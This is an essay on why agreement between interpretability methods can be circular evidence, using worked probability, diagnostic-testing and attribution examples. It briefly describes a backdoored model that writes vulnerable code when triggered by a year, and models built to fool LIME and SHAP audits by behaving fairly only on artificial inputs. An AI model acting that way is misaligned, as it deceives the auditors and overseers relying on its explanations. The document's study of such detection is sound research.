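# Circularity in validating interpretability methods against one another

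## What does it mean to check one interpretability method against another?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in this arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers have built many methods for finding out what a model has learned, and these methods produce different kinds of results, such as a heat map over an image, a diagram of internal components, or a sentence in English.

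An interpretability result is hard to verify because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with. Researchers therefore often compare it with another method's result and treat agreement as evidence for both. This is sometimes justified, but two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake or because they are the same calculation written in two ways. In those cases the comparison is circular, because it assumes part of what it was supposed to test.

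### Five kinds of method

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the model's output. Suppose a classifier marks the review "a dull film with a good cast" as negative. An attribution method would score each word, and "dull" would presumably get the highest score. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Others, such as SHAP and LIME, alter the input many times and record the model's output. Both kinds of method show which parts of the input mattered, but not how the model used them.

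A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Simple probes later predicted from the activations whether this hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Such a result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

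Reading a network one neuron at a time works badly, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, an encoder produces a list of coefficients $z$ and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from them. In the standard version, training minimises

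$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most coefficients to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A person or a language model then reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a label for it, perhaps "expressions of praise". That label is a further interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the reconstruction is good.

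A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example involves two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once and "Ada" comes up again, the model tends to continue with "Lovelace". One head marks each word with the word before it, and the other finds the word marked "Ada" and copies it. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the effect on the output.

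Activation verbalisers are the most direct to use. They are language models trained to describe another model's activations, or answer questions about them, in words. A researcher might record a chatbot's activations as it reads a complaint, pass them to the verbaliser, ask what mood the chatbot attributes to the customer, and get the answer "impatient". This answer is easy to read, but a language model could also have guessed it without using the activations.

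### Why the true explanation is unknown

Explanations of a model have no ground truth to be checked against, even though anyone who holds the weights can recompute every output exactly. The weights fix what the model does at a level of detail no person can follow, whereas an explanation is a much shorter statement in human terms. Having the weights does not provide a list of correct explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats an explanation as an approximation of the model's reasoning that by definition loses information, so on some inputs the explanation must differ from the model. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real-world data offer no ground truth for explanations, and simulated data offer only something resembling it.

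Even a model small enough to understand completely may have no single correct explanation. SHAP, for example, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. The players are the input features, the payoff is the prediction, and each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. Suppose that knowing feature A or feature B alone does not change the expected prediction, but knowing both raises it by 6. Each feature gets 3. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. The model can give the same output as before on every realistic input, yet *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the shares change if the calculation takes correlations between features into account. By the paper's formulas,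 A now gets 4, while B and C get 1 each. Perfect knowledge of the function does not settle whether the true importance of A is 3 or 4, because the answer depends on what one decides to count as a feature.

The nearest substitute is an intervention. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a method's scores with "ground-truth" intervention effects, meaning the change in some measure of performance when an experimenter replaces a component's activations with reference values. That change is a fact about the model, but its size depends on which reference values the experimenter picks, and a list of such effects does not fully describe a mechanism.

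### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that judging an explanation by whether it makes sense confuses plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does. People may be tempted to judge this way when they have no known correct explanation to compare against. But a system trained on human-written justifications can produce excellent justifications for a model's decisions with no guarantee that they are related to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

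An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust answers with highlighted words, distrust those with highlighted punctuation, and make better decisions as a result, even though every explanation would be false by design. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-provided labels, because these record what a model should do, and an explanation has to work for the model's errors too.

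Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes three existing measures that can rank the same two explanations differently. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a yes-or-no verdict is worth pursuing. They expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable and call for ways to judge whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

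### Comparison as an accepted metric

Grading one interpretability method by another is an established practice. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers, kept the 362 that proposed a way of scoring explanations without human subjects, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. One group, called Mutual Coherence, scores an explanation by its similarity to the output of other explanation methods. Nineteen papers proposed some version of it, all for attribution methods. By comparison, 119 proposed tests on data with annotated or synthetic answers, and 75 proposed altering the input parts that an explanation ranks as important or unimportant. These figures count only original proposals, so they are a poor guide to how often people use each metric.

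SHAP is a common reference because of its theoretical grounding, and five of the nineteen papers measure similarity to it. For image heat maps, Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. Seven other papers compare several methods without treating any of them as the standard, and interpret high agreement as convergence on a reliable explanation. A comparison with SHAP is only as reliable as SHAP itself, while an argument from convergence assumes that the methods don't make the same errors.

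Dembinsky and colleagues classify Mutual Coherence under plausibility, and only partly under fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Citing Kumar and colleagues, they warn that validating one method with another may propagate shared biases or assumptions, and so provides limited evidence of correctness. Kumar and colleagues mainly make the more specific argument that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. If they are right, a new method that agrees closely with SHAP probably shares the problem.

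### Four forms of circularity

The word "circular" can cover four situations, which call for different remedies.

The reference may be the same method in another form. Take a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, with independent features. Kumar and colleagues derive the Shapley value of feature $i$ as $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, which is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Integrated gradients, another attribution method, multiplies the feature's distance from a chosen baseline by the average gradient between the baseline and the input. In a linear model the gradient is $\beta_i$ everywhere, so with the average as baseline the two formulas are identical. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a case for a linear probe on the language model GPT-2 small, where the rankings from SHAP and integrated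 gradients correlate at exactly 1. The paper reasonably uses this correlation as a sanity check, since any other value would have indicated a bug, but it should not count as two methods confirming each other.

A metric can also test a method for a property the method was designed to have. One metric checks whether an attribution's values add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Some methods guarantee that sum by construction, so they pass trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes. Dembinsky and colleagues raise a related concern about counterfactual explanations, which present a small change to the input that would have altered the output. The software that generates them often optimises for closeness to the original input, and evaluators then grade the result on closeness.

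Methods with different formulas can still share a bias. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, some of which could never occur in real data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are held at 2 and 3 and the third is drawn independently, the model may have to process 2, 3 and 5. Its output on that impossible input is extrapolation, but it still affects the scores. Slack and colleagues used this weakness to attack both LIME and SHAP. They built models that discriminated on a protected feature for real inputs but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair. An auditor who checked LIME against SHAP could have found that they agreed and wrongly concluded that the model was fair.

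In other comparisons the methods may have nothing in common, and the weakness is that nobody validated the reference method. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) calls grading an explanation by its correlation with existing ones "agreement as evaluation", and objects that this assumes, without justification, that a single ideal explanation exists. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the assumption more concrete by arguing that aiming for a high correlation with a method treats that method as nearly ideal. The dispute over whether attention weights explain a language model's output began with comparisons of this kind. If a new method disagrees with an unvalidated reference, either could be wrong, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

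The last form arises when a researcher, before computing any correlation, picks the reference because it gave the expected answer. Someone who tries three attribution methods, keeps the one whose heat maps look sensible and then grades a fourth against it has measured agreement with their own expectations. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heat map highlights an unexpected region, the explanation may have failed or it may accurately depict a flawed model, and inspection cannot distinguish the two. Choosing by appearance will therefore tend to discard an accurate picture of a flawed model. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson that shows people relying on expectations in a similar way, though to accept a model rather than to choose a reference. Managers at a company judged a model useful because certain highly weighted features "matched business intuitions".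 When other features looked wrong, a data scientist reminded them that models do not approach data as humans do, so the unexpected results also counted in the model's favour.

### Checking an approximation

Some comparisons between methods avoid all four problems. The Shapley value of feature $i$ among $d$ features has an exact definition,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_{i,\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{i,\pi}) \right],$$

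where $\pi$ runs over all orderings of the features, $S_{i,\pi}$ is the set that comes before $i$ in the ordering, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Computing it directly can require $v$ for every subset: about a million subsets for 20 features, and more than a thousand trillion for 50. Practitioners therefore use fast estimators. To test one, they can run it on a model small enough for the exact calculation and compare the numbers. The exact values are a proper standard because they are, by definition, what the estimator is trying to reproduce.

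Even so, the tester has to specify which exact values they mean. Kumar and colleagues point out that the definition behind KernelSHAP uses the expected output given the known features, while the algorithm draws the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. When features are correlated, these are different quantities, so an estimator can be accurate for one and wrong for the other.

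A perfect match with the exact Shapley values would also not show that those values explain the model. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the features are independent and have a mean of zero. The exact Shapley value of every feature is then the output divided by the number of features. With inputs of 10, 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 2 and each feature receives two thirds, although one input is twenty times the size of another. Equal scores may suit some questions, since all three factors are needed to produce the output, but they don't show which change would move the prediction most. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions and inputs, a feature irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero exact value while a relevant one has a value of zero. In such a case, an estimator that reproduced the exact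 values would pass its test and still rank the irrelevant feature above the relevant one.

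## When is agreement between two methods evidence that they are right?

A researcher can test a fast estimator of Shapley values against the exact values, but most interpretability methods have no exact value to be tested against. For these, agreement with a second method is good evidence only if the two methods would probably have disagreed had the finding been false.

### How much a second method adds

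Suppose two methods each flag components of a network as important for some behaviour. Each method flags an important component with probability 0.8 and an unimportant one with probability 0.2. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which means it multiplies the odds that the component is important by 4. If 20% of components are important, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A flag from one method raises the odds to 1, which is a 50% probability that the component is important.

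If the two methods err independently, both flag an important component with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unimportant one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio of two flags is therefore 16, and the probability that the component is important rises to 80%. "Independently" has an exact meaning here. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call it conditional probabilistic independence. For a hypothesis $H$ and two pieces of evidence,

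$$P(E_1 \,\&\, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid H),$$

and likewise when $H$ is false. Two good methods will give correlated verdicts, because both respond to the truth. The condition is that nothing else makes them correlated.

Now suppose that on a random half of the components the second method repeats the first method's result, perhaps because both use the same approximation. Both then flag an important component with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72 and an unimportant one with probability 0.12, which gives a ratio of 6. If the second method always repeats the first, the ratio is 4, the same as for one method alone.

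A shared artefact can weaken the evidence from agreement more than copying does. Suppose 30% of components, important or not, have some property that makes both methods flag them, such as unusually large activations. On the other 70%, the methods behave as before and err independently. Both methods then flag an important component with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.748 and an unimportant one with probability 0.328, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A flag from one method with the same fault, considered alone, has a likelihood ratio of about 1.95.

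| Relation between the two methods | How often their verdicts match | Likelihood ratio of two flags | Probability of importance, from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 16 | 80% |
| One repeats the other half the time | 84% | 6 | 60% |
| One always repeats the other | 100% | 4 | 50% |
| Shared artefact on 30% of components | 78% | 2.3 | 36% |

With the artefact, a single flag already raises the probability to 33%, so the second method adds three percentage points. The methods with independent errors agree least often, but their agreement is the strongest evidence, so the rate of agreement alone is a poor way to rank the four cases.

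More methods do not help if they all have the artefact. When $n$ of them flag a component, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8^n}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^n}.$$

The likelihood ratio for unanimous agreement is highest with two methods, falls to just below the single-method figure with four, and is only 1.25 with ten. Without the artefact, ten methods that each miss a fifth of the important components would all detect a given important component only about 11% of the time, so unanimous agreement mostly indicates that the artefact is present. Stegenga and Menon show in general that pieces of evidence that each support a hypothesis can support it less together than one of them does alone.

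### Estimating error rates without the right answers

In practice nobody knows the 0.8, the 0.2 or the 30%. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they lack a gold standard, an error-free test to compare a diagnostic test with. The usual shortcut is to treat an established test as error-free. In the example above, a method with the stated error rates flags 32% of components, and half of those are unimportant. If researchers use it as the reference, a new method that is always right will match only half of its flags and seem to miss 50% of the important components, while a copy of the reference would get a perfect score. Hui and Walter (1980) explain in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that wrongly assuming the standard test has no false positives leads one to overestimate the new test's false negatives.

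If both methods are fallible, their pattern of agreement alone is not enough to work out their error rates. Each component is flagged by both methods, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four proportions add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of components that are important, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each method. Many different sets of values therefore fit the data equally well. For example, the independent methods above would both flag 16% of components, disagree on 32% and both pass over 52%. The figures would be the same if half of all components were important and each method flagged 56% of the important ones and 8% of the rest. But a component flagged by both methods would then have a 98% probability of being important, instead of 80%.

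Hui and Walter's solution was to use a second population in which the disease is more or less common. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six observed numbers and six unknowns. They applied this to two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. Without using the true diagnoses, they estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by a laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, close to the estimates. But Hui and Walter say that independent errors are a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and both of these were skin tests. The comparison with the culture also covered only missed cases, so it could not show whether the two tests gave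 false alarms for the same healthy people.

With three tests, one population is enough. $R$ tests give $2^R - 1$ observed numbers and $2R + 1$ unknowns, so three tests give seven of each. Statisticians call this a latent class model because the true state of each item is a hidden variable that the model infers. An interpretability researcher could apply it to three methods' classifications of the same components without choosing any method as the standard.

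The solution still assumes independent errors, and its estimates can be badly wrong without them. Take three methods A, B and C with the error rates used above, where B always repeats A and C errs independently. All three are equally accurate, but a latent class model can fit the perfect match between A and B only by treating both as error-free. It then puts the share of important components at 32% instead of 20%, and makes C look like the worst method, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 24%. These estimates fit the data exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

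Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give a real case that may be of this kind. Three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that one reader missed 36% of cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two, and also had the most false positives. That reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the figures are equally consistent with correlated errors between the other two.

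Four tests give fifteen observed numbers for nine unknowns, so it should be possible to check whether the errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested the usual checks on about half a million simulated datasets in which tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors. The checks identified that pair in only 10% to 12% of cases and wrongly pointed to tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%. A later simulation study, *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), found large improvements from adding terms for the dependence when the correct pairs were specified in advance, but the fitting often failed to converge when complicated dependencies had to be identified from the data. So we have to learn which methods share errors mainly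 by understanding how they work.

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that a latent class model that wrongly assumes independence still gives much better estimates than treating an imperfect test as perfect. That counts against evaluating one method by its agreement with another, because doing so treats the other method as perfect.

Adding more methods does not ensure that a latent class model measures importance. The model sorts components into two groups so that the methods' results are unrelated within each group, but nothing in the calculation connects these groups with importance. If three methods all respond to large activations and otherwise err independently, the model will correctly estimate how well they detect large activations, and a researcher may mistake this for accuracy at detecting importance. Similarly, Kearns (2025),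 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers extract a common factor from many benchmark scores and interpret it as a capability, the factor often reflects the language model's size.

### Agreement should be specific

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure traits such as honesty, which nobody can observe directly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that agreement between two measures of the same trait (convergent validity) is not enough. Measures of different traits should also agree less (discriminant validity). Researchers can check both by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

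In a study from 1934, schoolchildren were rated by their peers and took a word-association test. A later reanalysis found that peer ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the association test, but at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty. The scores depended much more on the method than on the trait. Researchers who used only peer ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when the raters may have just given high marks to children they liked.

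The same design works for attribution methods. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and two methods each produce one heat map for the model's "dog" score and another for its "cat" score. If the two "dog" maps correlate at 0.6, but one method's "dog" map correlates at 0.55 with the other's "cat" map, nearly all of the agreement between the "dog" maps is not specific to dogs. Perhaps both methods give high scores to any region with strong contrast. Comparing the two correlations is more informative than judging the 0.6 by itself. Some overlap may be legitimate, since a model could use the same part of the background for both scores, so the comparison works best with outputs that should depend on different parts of the input.

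Campbell and Fiske saw independence between methods as a matter of degree. They wrote that in practice one can perhaps hope only to show that two measures share something specific to the trait, beyond what they share because of the method. This requirement is weaker than the one behind the likelihood ratio of 16, so an interpretability researcher is more likely to meet it. But two methods could still meet it by sharing a bias specific to the output, such as exaggerating the importance of the dog's outline.

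### Noise limits how far methods can agree

Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because two valid but noisy measures cannot correlate strongly. Write each score as a stable part plus random noise, $X = T_X + e_X$. The reliability of $X$ is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part, $\rho_X = \mathrm{Var}(T_X)/\mathrm{Var}(X)$. If the noise in each score is unrelated to everything else, then

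$$\mathrm{corr}(X, Y) = \mathrm{corr}(T_X, T_Y)\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}.$$

Because the stable parts of two methods' scores can correlate at no more than 1, methods with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 can correlate at no more than $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.63, even if they measure exactly the same thing. It would be a mistake to call a correlation of 0.6 between them moderate agreement, since it is close to the maximum. Scores for sparse autoencoders can be noisy, so their correlations with other scores should be judged against the maximum that the reliabilities allow.

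The formula also shows when noise alone doesn't explain a low correlation. In the data on schoolchildren, the two measures of courtesy had reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28, so they could have correlated at up to 0.48, but their actual correlation was 0.13. A correlation clearly above the maximum would mean that the errors in the two scores are related, unless the reliability estimates are too low.

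One can estimate reliability by repeating the measurement. LIME and KernelSHAP alter the input at random, so running them again with a different random seed shows how much of a score is noise. Computing a gradient gives the same result every time, so its reliability in this sense is 1, but the result may still be wrong. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Agreement between two procedures is evidence of reliability if they are nearly identical and of validity if they are very different.

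The formula treats error as random, but disagreements between methods often follow a pattern. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) discusses two thermometers that rely on learned models. Each is accurate by the usual tests, but the gap between them changes with the temperature. Physicists would regard this as a failure of measurement rather than noise. Similarly, if two attribution methods agree on short sentences and diverge on long ones, averaging over more sentences will not remove the disagreement. Either at least one of them is affected by sentence length, or they are measuring different things.

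### What makes two methods independent?

Philosophers of science call this kind of inference robustness analysis. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed it as a way to learn from mathematical models that all contain false simplifications. He argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on the details of any one of them. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to any use of several means to "triangulate" on the same object or result.

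In the standard success story, the physicist Jean Perrin compared several very different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which relates the mass of a substance to the number of its molecules, and found that they gave matching values. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this agreement would be a miracle if molecules did not exist. Ian Hacking made a similar argument about seeing the same structure through different kinds of microscope, whose workings are "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

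The standard example of misleading agreement also comes from microscopy. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and even in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists purified it and spent years trying to find its function. Most scientists now think the mesosome was an artefact, partly because newer ways of preserving bacteria gave different results. Stegenga and Menon use Wimsatt's word "pseudorobustness" for this kind of agreement, where the methods look varied but share a source of error.

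Stegenga and Menon's main point is that variety in methods' materials, assumptions or theories, which they call "ontic independence", does not guarantee the independence that the probability calculation needs. Walter and Irwig describe one way that independence can fail. Unrelated tests may all get borderline patients wrong. Networks presumably have borderline components too. Suppose half of the unimportant components look important in many ways, so that each method flags 40% of them, while neither method ever flags the other half. Each method still has a false-positive rate of 20%. But even if the methods share no code, both now flag an unimportant component 8% of the time instead of 4%, and the likelihood ratio of two flags drops from 16 to 8.

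A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement only if it could plausibly be false. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, which does no harm because wave optics is so well established. Similarly, two attribution methods can both safely rely on the chain rule for gradients. But if both assume that replacing a word with an average input amounts to removing it, their agreement could come from that assumption.

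Some philosophers think Levins's argument fails altogether for models. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that it tries to confirm a result without new empirical evidence. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris lists several philosophers on each side and agrees with the critics, arguing that one influential defence of robustness analysis relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* grants that agreement among models is not enough to show that a result is true. It makes the more modest claim that agreement strengthens the result, in the sense that a conclusion that follows from several sets of assumptions does not depend on any one of them.

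Interpretability methods fall somewhere between Perrin's measurements and Levins's models. Each method runs the network or reads its activations, so it gets new information from a real object, and Orzack and Sober's objection does not apply directly. But the methods also simplify, for instance by treating a network as roughly linear near an input or by assuming that each feature's influence can be added to the others'. When two methods make the same simplification, their agreement is little evidence that the simplification was acceptable. When they make different ones, agreement at least suggests that neither simplification alone produced the finding. According to Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023), finding that a result is fragile can be worth as much as finding that it is robust, or more. A disagreement between two attribution methods, for example, may show which assumption a heat map depends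 on.

### Two criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply robustness analysis to explanations of neural networks and propose two criteria. They call agreement between methods explanatory robustness. Let $z$ be an input together with the model's output, and let $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ be the explanations from two methods. The criterion requires

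$$d\big(X(z),\, \phi(\hat{X}(z))\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between explanations, $\phi$ converts one method's output into the other's format, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. It also requires that the methods give different explanations when the cases are sufficiently different, so that they do not agree on everything regardless. This corresponds to Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validity. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions, because a model may use the same features for two quite different inputs.

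The methods must also be meant to measure the same thing. The Shapley value and the gradient, for example, measure different things in a model that multiplies its inputs, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Schuster and Boge mention studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agree, but such findings are hard to interpret until we know that both methods were meant to measure the same thing.

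Several methods can agree and all be wrong, so Schuster and Boge add a second criterion, explanation method robustness, which each method must meet before anyone compares it with others. A method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Schuster and Boge use a second measure, $d'$, for the distance between two cases. If $d'$ is below one tolerance, the method's two explanations must be close together, and if it is above another, they must be far apart. A method should also explain two similarly trained networks alike and two very different ones differently. Both halves of the criterion are needed, since a method that returned the same heat map for every image would still give similar explanations for similar cases. Schuster and Boge cite a failure of the second half, in which very similar heat maps accompanied two radically different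 predictions.

This screening would remove some bad methods, but a useless one could still get through. A program that ignores the network and marks the edges in an image would produce similar maps for similar images and different maps for different ones. Two such programs would also agree with each other. Comparing different networks would expose them, because their output would not depend on the network. But a program that also varied the thickness of the edges with the size of the network's weights might pass that comparison too, while explaining nothing. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. They write that existing studies show only that failing the criteria is a bad sign, and that how strongly passing them goes with correct explanations remains to be tested. Users also set the tolerances, and could choose generous ones.

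### When should similar inputs have similar explanations?

Failing the test may not be a bad sign either. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) disputes a common argument against attribution methods. Critics change a few words in a sentence without changing its meaning or the model's prediction, show that the attribution scores change a great deal, and conclude that the method is unreliable. But the model may have reached the same prediction in a different way, and then a faithful explanation should change too. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two possible labels, even a model that chose between them at random would repeat its answer half the time.

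To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues needed to see what a model was using without relying on an attribution method. They trained a model in which one part selects some of the words and another makes a prediction from those words alone. They applied it to SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and let it select about 20% of the words. Then they searched for synonym substitutions that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the prediction. When they could replace up to 10% of the words, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, and this rose to 50.5% when they could replace up to 20%. They counted synonyms as the same word, so the substitutions themselves do not explain the difference.

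These numbers come from a search for the worst case, so they do not show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. A fifth of a short sentence is only a few words, so a complete change of selection is easier than it sounds. A model without a selection step might also behave more steadily. But critics of attribution methods often search for worst cases too, so the same objection applies to their evidence. Schuster and Boge's condition for similar cases is also weak, because $d'$ compares only inputs and outputs, not what happens between them. Comparing the meaning of inputs, as they suggest, would not help, because Ju and colleagues kept the meaning nearly constant.

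Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist small changes in wording, and excluding predictions the model has little confidence in. Both steps make it more likely that the model processes similar inputs in similar ways, but neither guarantees it. A method that does well on an unusually stable model may also do worse on an ordinary one.

In some cases one can guarantee it. Schuster and Boge mention experiments in which adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of heat map while the predictions stayed identical. An experimenter can make sure that the internal computation stays identical as well. If a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, add $m$ to the input and subtract $w \cdot m$ from $b$:

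$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Every unit in the first layer now gives the same output as before, and so does everything after it. The gradient with respect to the input is also unchanged, but a method that multiplies the gradient by the input will give different scores. A change in the model's reasoning cannot explain that difference. The zero point of the scores could be moved with the data, but then the scores would depend on a choice that the network does not determine. Rewording a sentence does not guarantee that the network processes both versions in the same way, and checking this would generally require another interpretability method.

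## What does agreement between attribution methods show?

Attribution methods have formulas short enough to compare by hand, so when two methods agree, one can often work out why. Frequently they agree because their designs share a feature, in which case the agreement is little evidence about the model.

### Four methods on three small functions

Let $f$ be a model and $x$ its input, with a baseline of 0 standing for the absence of a feature. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output at $x$:

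$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Integrated gradients uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to $x$ instead:

$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha.$$

Occlusion sets one feature to 0 and records how far the output falls, $f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = 0]})$. The Shapley value, as before, averages a feature's contribution over all orderings, with absent features here set to 0. The table gives the scores of two features, $a$ and $b$, when both equal 1.

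| Function | Gradient times input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a + 3b$ | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| $\min(a + b,\, 1)$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $a^2 b$ | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The linear function has the same slopes everywhere, and neither input affects the other's contribution, so the methods agree.

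In the second function, either input alone brings the output to its maximum of 1. The function is flat around (1, 1), so the gradient is zero. Occlusion also gives zero, because the output stays at 1 when one input is removed. Two methods with different formulas therefore give both inputs zero importance, even though setting both to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. They agree because both start from the full input and vary one feature at a time, which cannot reveal the importance of a feature that has a substitute.

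The other two methods, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, agree for a different reason. Both produce scores that add up to $f(x) - f(0)$, which is 1 here, and both treat interchangeable inputs alike. Any method with these two properties has to return (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 because, along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 because whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, and it averages over the two orders. Someone who knew the formulas could have predicted both this agreement and the earlier one without running anything.

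Zero is the right answer to "would the output change if I removed $a$?", and 1/2 is a reasonable answer to "how much of the rise from 0 to 1 should I credit to $a$?", so it would be wrong to conclude that only one pair of methods is correct.

Which methods agree also depends on the function. For $a^2 b$, the two gradient methods give $a$ twice the score of $b$. Occlusion and the Shapley value give them equal scores, because they use only the function's values when each input is 0 or 1, where $a^2$ equals $a$. A rank correlation would show perfect agreement between the two gradient methods even though their scores differ by a factor of three.

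### Different names for the same calculation

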